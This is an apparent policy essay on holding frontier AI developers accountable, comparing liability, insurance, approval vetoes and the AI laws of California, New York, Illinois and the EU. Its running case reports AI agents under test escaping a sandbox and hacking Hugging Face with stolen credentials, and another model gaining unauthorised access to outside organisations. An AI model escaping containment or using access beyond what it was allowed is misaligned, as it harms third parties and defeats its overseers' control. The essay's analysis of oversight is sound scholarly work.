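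Compulsory insurance would commit an insurer to paying damages that the company could not. An insurer that stood to lose billions would want to inspect the safeguards, and could charge careless developers more. In the example, though, the company would need $900 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, and probably no group of insurers would sell it. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which do not exist for catastrophes of this kind. If an insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and the insured company will have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. A smaller compulsory policy could still be useful for harms in the billions.

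### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and other software. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company acknowledged its system had escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated, and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into the servers.

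Most of the further detail comes from California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. According to an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

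OpenAI knew more about its agents than any official could, but by its own account it still did not know what they were doing. This weakens the argument that liability is justified by the company's better knowledge.

Cheng (2026), in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that the attack did no serious damage, although the state alleges that Hugging Face had to put its whole security team on the repairs for two weeks. A near miss like this gives a court something to act on before a catastrophe.

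### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that Bonta wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. Less than seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation behind it in a San Francisco court.

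California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". By his account, OpenAI strips safeguards from its models during experiments, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it watched these tests. No court has ruled on these allegations.

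The case rests on older and more general law than SB 53. The cover of the complaint cites two provisions. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices of every kind. The other lets public authorities end a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or endangers the community at large. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes Bonta describing the suit as an action "to enforce California's consumer protection laws" and to abate the nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to cite breaches of other statutes as unlawful practices, but even if the case included a breach of SB 53 that way, the penalties would still be those of the general law.

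SB 53 may not have covered the incident at Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either in this case. A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

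Bonta is asking for four things:

- civil penalties of $2,500 against each of the two defendants for each violation
- disgorgement, which means giving up profits made from the unlawful practices
- an injunction against those practices
- abatement of the alleged nuisance

The penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000. If the court counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, each defendant would owe $44 million, for a total of $88 million. A count based on misleading statements to customers might be higher. Disgorgement is harder to estimate, because tests of unreleased models earn no direct profit. The injunction probably matters most, since it could change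 how OpenAI runs its next tests.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort, publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

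The two sides disagree most sharply about that last point. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards allowed autonomous AI agents* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, adds that the complaint alleges OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the suit. If both figures are right, outsiders knew of about a third of the incidents. Some of the rest may have been minor, but the chance of punishment, d in the arithmetic, depends heavily on what the company has to disclose, so a weak duty to explain will also weaken the threat of a penalty.

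The laws Bonta is using were in force long before July. If his allegations are true, the threat of liability did not make OpenAI careful enough to prevent the attack. This is only one failure, and nobody can count the incidents that fear of a lawsuit has prevented. Still, it weakens the case for relying on general law alone, because OpenAI was prominent and wealthy, and had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

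The courts are also slow compared with AI development. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and a judgment could take years. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, more than six weeks before Bonta sued. The report mentions no other interruption to training. A court can sometimes act faster by granting a preliminary injunction, but the plaintiff must then persuade a judge before all the evidence is available.

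Four days before Bonta filed his suit, a group of nonprofits filed a broader one against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), refers to reports that several developers were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. It seeks an injunction and no damages. A judge who granted one would have to decide what makes a sandbox secure and how closely a company must watch its agents. Shavell expected regulators to know too little about these questions, and a judge has fewer technical staff than most regulators.

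## What a power to block a model in advance adds

In the California lawsuit, a judge must decide what OpenAI should have done before July. An agency with an advance veto could have asked OpenAI that question before the tests began and refused permission if the answer was poor. This power is stronger than a duty to explain or a fine, but scholars disagree about whether it is a form of accountability.

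### Accountability or control

*Mapping accountability* (Lindberg 2013) treats accountability as one of several ways to limit power, alongside economic pressure, public shame and violence. In its scheme, a principal gives an agent the power to decide some matter. Once the agent has acted, the principal can demand information and reasons, and punish a failure to provide them. The agent needs real discretion, because an agent with no choice has nothing to answer for. A veto fits this scheme badly because the agency steps in before the company acts and takes over the decision that the company would otherwise have had to defend.

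Bovens makes a similar distinction between accountability and control, drawing on the political scientist Richard Mulgan, who asked in the title of a 2000 article whether accountability was "an ever expanding concept". Control means having power over someone, including through orders, financial incentives and laws. These are not accountability in themselves, because the actor can respond to them without explaining anything. A ban on training models above a certain size would be control of this kind, since a company could comply just by staying below the limit.

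Yet Bovens also lists a veto among the consequences an actor may face, since some forums can block or amend an actor's decisions. Lindberg thinks definitions like Bovens's blur the difference between accountability and other constraints on power, and the veto is a good example of his concern.

Defenders of the veto can reply that an applicant for approval is fully answerable, because it must supply the facts, justify its plan and take questions from someone who can refuse. This meets Lindberg's condition that the principal can punish a failure to explain, since the agency can turn down an applicant that will not answer. The timing is also less of a problem than it seems, because by the time a company asks to release a model, it has already trained it, tested it and chosen its safeguards, and it has to account for all of that. The company keeps its discretion over what to build and how to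 make it safe, and loses only the final decision on release.

The reply works for a veto that comes with a hearing. But if an official phones a company and forbids a launch without asking anything, the official has controlled the company and nobody has given an account. So whether a veto counts as accountability depends mostly on the procedure around it.

A veto can also weaken accountability later. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that responsibility is "null and void when nobody knows who is responsible". If an approved model causes a disaster, the company can cite the agency's approval in its defense, and the agency can say it relied on the company's data.

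### The choices in designing a veto

Lawmakers first have to choose the stage at which officials can block a model, which could be before training, internal use or release. Acting earlier covers more of the danger, but officials who decide before training can examine only a plan, the company's security and the results of smaller models. Before release, they may have months of experience with the model itself.

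They must also decide who bears the burden of proof. In the invented case, the managers and some of the safety staff disagree about whether the model's refusals will hold. That disagreement keeps the model off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but not if the agency has to show that it is dangerous. Evidence about new models is often limited, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the wording of the standard does.

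The effect of a power to block a model still depends on the standard the agency applies. "Adequate safeguards" leaves a lot to the agency's judgement, while a numerical limit on risk may require more precision than anyone can supply. A standard can also be absolute or comparative. Under a comparative standard, the agency might approve a dangerous model because a rival already sells one that is nearly as dangerous, so a wrong approval makes the next one easier to justify.

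Ррowers to block also differ in what happens if the agency does not respond. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it. Companies planning a large merger there must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless the authorities have intervened. An overworked agency would hold back safe AI models under the medicine rule and let dangerous ones through under the merger rule.

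A deadline protects companies from endless review only if officials can't restart it each time they ask another question. The law also has to specify who can appeal a refusal and whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. If an appeal suspends the refusal, a company could launch the model the day it appeals.

Four common arrangements combine these choices differently.

| Arrangement | What officials judge | What happens if they do nothing | Familiar example |
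|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company's competence and procedures | The company cannot start work | A driving licence |
| Approval of each model | One model and its safeguards | The model stays off the market | A new medicine |
| Notice and waiting period | The model, if they choose to examine it | The company goes ahead when the period ends | A large merger |
| Stop order | A model already in use | People go on using it | A product recall |

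A licensed developer could release models without further approval, just as a licensed driver doesn't ask permission for each journey. That saves time, but it offers little protection against a model with an ability that nobody expected. The agency can also withdraw a licence, which is a severe sanction because it would threaten the whole business. Lawmakers would probably want a stop order too, for dangers that appear after approval.

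### What prior blocking secures

A veto can prevent the first catastrophe, because an agency needs only a reason to expect harm before it can refuse a release. A court usually has to wait for an incident or a breach.

A veto also works on a company that could never pay for the harm. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution was worth only $50 million to a company that considered only its expected legal bill. Suppose releasing the model would earn the company $2 billion, and the agency will refuse the release without the precaution. The company now compares $300 million with $2 billion and takes the precaution, however large the possible disaster and however small its chance of being sued. A large enough fine for omitting the precaution could achieve the same, so a veto has this advantage over damages but not over every kind of punishment.

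The veto also needs penalties behind it, because a company could launch a model without asking. Everyone would notice an unauthorised public launch, so a penalty would be nearly certain, but unauthorised internal use is much easier to hide.

The most distinctive benefit of a power to block a model in advance is that it gives companies a reason to provide information. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. A company that obstructed an agency whose approval it needed would still be waiting for that approval. Where silence leads to refusal, the company has to persuade the agency, and the agency can wait until it does.

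When a company needs approval to release a model, it will want to show officials any reassuring test results, so they can take a missing result as a bad sign. Companies with middling results then want to disclose them too, to avoid looking like the worst. But this pressure to disclose works only if officials know which tests a company could have run and can check what it submits. A company might also avoid bad news by not running a test, so the agency has to name the tests it requires or run them itself. Under a notice rule, by contrast, a company has an incentive to tell officials as little as the form allows, because it is then less likely to hear from them before the waiting period ends.

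### What a veto needs in order to work

The value of a veto depends on how well the agency's test separates dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models over several years, and 10 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The agency then refuses 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and approves 2 dangerous ones. It blocks most of the dangerous models, although just over half of its refusals are mistaken. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the agency would refuse 45 safe models and approve 5 dangerous ones. Whether either result is acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how much is lost by delaying a safe one, a question researchers have studied for medicines.

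Testing AI models is hard because a result covers only the kinds of misuse that testers tried, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the science of risk assessment is so weak that contested judgement calls are unavoidable. He still wants the government to have the power to block models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that this power has many huge problems but is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

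The agency also needs people who can tell a sound safety argument from one that only seems plausible. The companies it oversees want to hire the same people and can pay them more. The agency could rely on outside testers instead, but a tester whose next contract depends on the company has a reason to be lenient.

Lastly, a veto does not protect anyone from a model that is in use before the review. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in the July attack, so a rule requiring approval for release would not have stopped them. A rule about internal use would not have stopped them either, unless the law counted testing as use. Approval also depends on tests, so an agency that demands more of them may create more chances for a model to escape. The agency would have to set rules for the testing environment before it saw any results.

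Developers in other countries also pose a problem. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for an increasingly broad veto. In June 2026 he compared AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This proposal applied to release, through an ex ante veto and a stop order. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would also cover training.

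Three of the five parts of Amodei's outline mainly concern explanation and checking. Companies would assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei adds a blocking power to the testing. The government could use a well-defined administrative process to stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

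The fourth part, which he calls a speed limit, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that in turn build better ones. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The fifth part would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, calls the combination of this and the power to block training "something close to a license to train".

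That label is slightly off in the terms used here, because officials would judge particular models rather than a company's general fitness. The blocking power has the widest possible trigger and a standard that leaves a lot to judgement. Amodei writes of an "ability to block", which suggests that a company may proceed unless officials object. If so, the government would have to prove that a model should be blocked, and the public would bear the risk if officials did nothing. That makes the power weaker than a requirement to approve each model. The capability thresholds are closer to approval, since a company that had passed one would presumably have to show that its safeguards had kept up. Members of Congress have also proposed bills that include blocking powers.

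The speed limit belongs with waiting periods. It restricts one use of a model and ends unless the agency extends it, so officials don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. But they must still decide which models count as significantly more capable, and a company might try to avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements.

The wait would limit self-improvement. If each model must wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, a chain of such models can grow by about four a year, however fast they work. A 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which allows about 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to competition and pressure from investors. These pressures help explain why he wants a law that binds every company.

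Lifland supports the idea but thinks the proposed wait is too short. His group modeled a wait of 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with great uncertainty. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher about the voluntary version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car.

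### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a column by the Axios journalists VandeHei and Allen.

There is a serious worry that any veto would favour established AI companies. A company with thousands of staff can prepare a long application more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside it and observes a waiting period, so it could comply with a law modelled on its practices more easily than its rivals could. The agency would also need advice from the few people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies or hope to.

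*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on approval. Liability avoids giving an agency the power to block models, but it brings back the problem of harms too large for a company to pay for. This might not trouble Sacks, since he thinks the fears are overblown. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that they were "becoming a panic". His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about how likely a catastrophe is, which no agency design would settle.

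Amodei's readiness to slow his own company is weak evidence against the charge, because a rule that also slows every rival may suit a company that is ahead. His position on other laws is better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry seeking shelter would normally want a single national standard instead, with immunity for companies that meet it. Keeping liability also partly answers Mill's problem, because an approved company would still have to pay if it had failed to take reasonable care.

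A broad power to judge "unacceptable risk" leaves much more room for lobbying, and so for capture, than a fixed waiting period does. A waiting period gives officials few favours to hand out, and it would fall first on whichever company had the most capable model. Someone can also be suspicious of the companies without reaching Sacks's conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

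### Who holds the agency to account

An agency that can forbid a launch has a great deal of power over a company and, indirectly, over everyone who would have used the model. Bovens notes that in a chain of delegation the same body can be a forum in one relation and an actor in the next. For example, a minister questions civil servants and then answers to parliament. The agency that hears a developer's case also has to explain itself to somebody. This became a practical matter in June 2026, when the US government held back three models.

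The agency should first publish the criteria for its decisions, because without them nobody can tell whether a decision is bad or merely unwelcome. Lindberg makes the general point that accountability requires some standard for judging conduct. The agency should also explain in writing how the criteria apply to the model. If it writes only that a model "poses unacceptable risk", the company can't fix the fault and a court can't assess the decision. Full reasons might describe how to misuse the model, so the agency may have to publish a shortened version and show the rest to a judge in private.

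Judges who review an agency's decision usually ask whether the agency had the legal power to make it, followed its procedure and had a rational basis for its conclusion, rather than deciding the technical question afresh. This kind of review suits a court with few technical staff, and it can expose favouritism or a political motive. It is less useful against an honest mistake in a difficult test. It may also come too late for a company whose rival is three weeks behind, unless the court can hear urgent cases quickly.

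Appeals also tend to push the agency toward approval. A company whose model is blocked knows it at once and has the money to sue. The people whom a wrongly approved model will harm don't yet know who they are, so nobody may challenge the approval until the harm is done. An agency that expects lawsuits only over its refusals has a reason to approve doubtful models. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by allowing outside groups to challenge an approval before the model goes on sale.

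## Which powers the frontier AI laws of 2024 to 2026 create

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed five measures with rules for developers of the most capable models. Four became law, and California's governor vetoed the other. All five rely mainly on duties to explain, with fines for companies that breach them. None requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and only the EU's law gives officials the power to take a model off the market.

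### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers would have needed a safety protocol, protection against cyberattacks, and a means of shutting the model down completely before they could begin training. An independent auditor would have checked the developer every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

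SB 1047 would also have forbidden a developer to release a covered model, or to use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of it causing or enabling a disaster such as mass casualties. The developer would have judged that risk itself, so no official would have had a veto in advance. If the Attorney General disagreed with the developer's judgment, he could have asked a court for a penalty or an injunction. The developer would also have controlled the shutdown switch.

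The penalties were much larger than California's current ones. For a first violation, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

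Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then set up the expert group whose report recommended the "trust but verify" approach. The legislature tried again in 2025 with a bill that left out the shutdown switch, the audits and the penalties tied to computing costs.

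### A company's own promises as law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires every large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework, which must also cover risks from internal use. The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, but it must then comply with what it has written, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments made similar promises, but nobody could take them to court for breaking them.

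In the invented case, the company states in its framework that the model's help with biological weapons is intolerable without sufficient safeguards. If the managers launch despite their safety staff's doubts, the Attorney General has to prove only that the company did not do what it promised in its framework. He does not have to prove that the model has hurt anyone, or that a sensible company would have waited.

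How hard it is to prove a breach depends on the framework's wording. If the framework promises only that safeguards will be sufficient, the managers can reply that they judged them sufficient, and an email from a worried colleague shows only that people disagreed. A launch after three days would be an obvious breach of a framework that promised no release until outside testers had spent two weeks trying, and failing, to get past the model's refusals. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones. SB 53 counters this slightly by listing topics that every framework must address, such as the developer's thresholds and how it decides on a release, but a company can address a topic without committing itself to much.

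A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could arguably weaken a clause that would prevent a launch, launch the next day, and publish the change weeks later. But it could not keep the change secret for long, and SB 53 also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. Under the law, openly withdrawing a promise is therefore much less risky than breaking it while claiming to keep it.

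Developers must explain themselves to several audiences. The public gets the framework and, before each new frontier model is released, a report on that model, though companies may redact trade secrets and security details. California's Office of Emergency Services gets reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office cannot reject a framework or block a model's release.

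The Midas Project's two complaints about OpenAI rely on the rule that a company must follow its own framework. Courts have not yet decided how precise a promise must be before they can find that a company broke it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the deployment of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

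New York still goes further than California in two respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish an annual report, though this office has no veto either. California divides this work between an emergency agency and a busy Attorney General, so New York will be the first state with a body whose main job is to monitor what frontier developers report to it.

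Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

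The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. It must also give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

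But the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. In the invented case, an auditor could read the novices' results and the safety staff's objections and conclude that the launch had broken the framework, though perhaps not until many months afterwards. The audit would still make punishment more likely, because the Attorney General would no longer depend on an employee or a campaign group to notice the breach.

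These laws could matter well beyond the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, since developers release their models across the country. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus on regulation through published safety frameworks, which nobody has to approve.

### Recall without approval in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as examples of such risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations,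 a tenth of the American threshold.

The company that provides such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks that may come from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*), protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. An official code of practice describes how to meet these duties, and *Article 55* allows providers who do not follow the code to show that other means are adequate. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, but does not have to wait for an answer before selling it.

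A company can launch a model in Europe without permission, as it can in California, but the rules differ after launch. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model itself. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, this access may include the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the Commission's evaluators were doing, because the company could otherwise study the evaluation and train its next model to pass it.

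The European Commission's *Article 93*, an official copy of the central provision, lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request. It can ask a provider to comply with certain basic duties. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. This resembles the Californian rule that makes a framework binding, except that in Europe the Commission has to accept the offer first.

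The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. A company with four quarters like Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would have a turnover of $68 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is roughly the fine needed, in the earlier arithmetic, to make a $1 billion precaution worth taking. However, the EU calculates the maximum from the previous financial year's turnover, so a company growing very fast faces a smaller maximum relative to its current turnover.

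A recall request is therefore a stop order backed by a large fine, and the Commission must justify the request. The provider has a right to be heard before any fine, with at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A recall applies only to the European market, so the company could continue to sell the model elsewhere and use it in its own offices.

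In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it has opened formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". That amounts to an ex ante veto, with strict conditions. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find that the company appears, at first sight, to have broken the law. Article 93 provides only for requests, so a company might argue in court that an implementing regulation cannot add a power to give orders.

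In the invented case, the company's refusals might well be such an apparent breach, because the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks and some of the company's staff think it has not done so. But the launch is three weeks ahead of a rival's, and the Commission could stop it only if officials saw the test results in time. Under an approval rule, officials would not have to hurry, because the company could not launch until they approved.

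The table compares the five measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Threshold | What the developer must explain, and to whom | Penalty and who can seek it | Power to halt, restrict or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047: vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Safety protocol, to the public and the Attorney General; incidents, to the Attorney General | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%; Attorney General | A court could have enforced the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
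| EU AI Act: Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Technical documents, test results and serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission | Requests to restrict, withdraw or recall; urgent interim orders |
| California SB 53: in force | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework and model reports, to the public; incidents and internal risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation; Attorney General | None |
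| New York RAISE Act as amended: in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Framework, to the public; incidents, to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; Attorney General | None |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: in force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Very similar to the other two states | Much as in the other two states, plus a yearly audit report to the public, the emergency agency and the Attorney General | DLA Piper calls the law's substance very similar to the other two states' | None |

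### What the Commission has done with its powers

Five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had begun by asking selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. She said some developers had received none because her staff had already been in close dialogue with them.

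The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern agents that escaped during tests. In one case an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech five days later, she also mentioned external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

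Moving from voluntary documents to a formal request has legal consequences, because Article 101 also allows a fine of up to 3% of turnover for failing to answer a request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The fine can apply even if the company's conduct turns out to be lawful. California's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering with blog posts and redacted messages. Under EU law, a company that did this would risk such a fine.

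On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that officials also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any EU-based organisations. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company.

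Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can end in a fine. It would give officials little new access, because the implementing regulation allows them to request documents and evaluate models beforehand. The AI Office will have few specialists for this work. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Whether the Act covers testing at all

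Both sets of attacks happened while the companies were testing their models, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to testing. Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them a strong text to cite. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. Article 2(6) separately excludes models that exist only for scientific research, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell their products, so Article 2(8) is more useful to them.

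The best reply is that the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and that this duty would mean little if nothing that happened during development could breach it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, officials would be checking whether a company that already sells powerful models in Europe has a sound way of assessing the risks it creates, rather than regulating the test itself.

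The lawyers can answer that the two provisions are compatible without that reading. A company might owe the duty only for a model that it eventually sells, and would then also have to account for the risks of developing it. A model that never left the laboratory would fall outside the Act. The lawyers can also point out that the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union, and much of this testing takes place in the United States.

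The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The escaped agents did reach the real world, but the phrase more naturally describes a deliberate trial outside a laboratory. It would be odd for a company to lose the exclusion because its sandbox failed, although that is when the public most needs protection.

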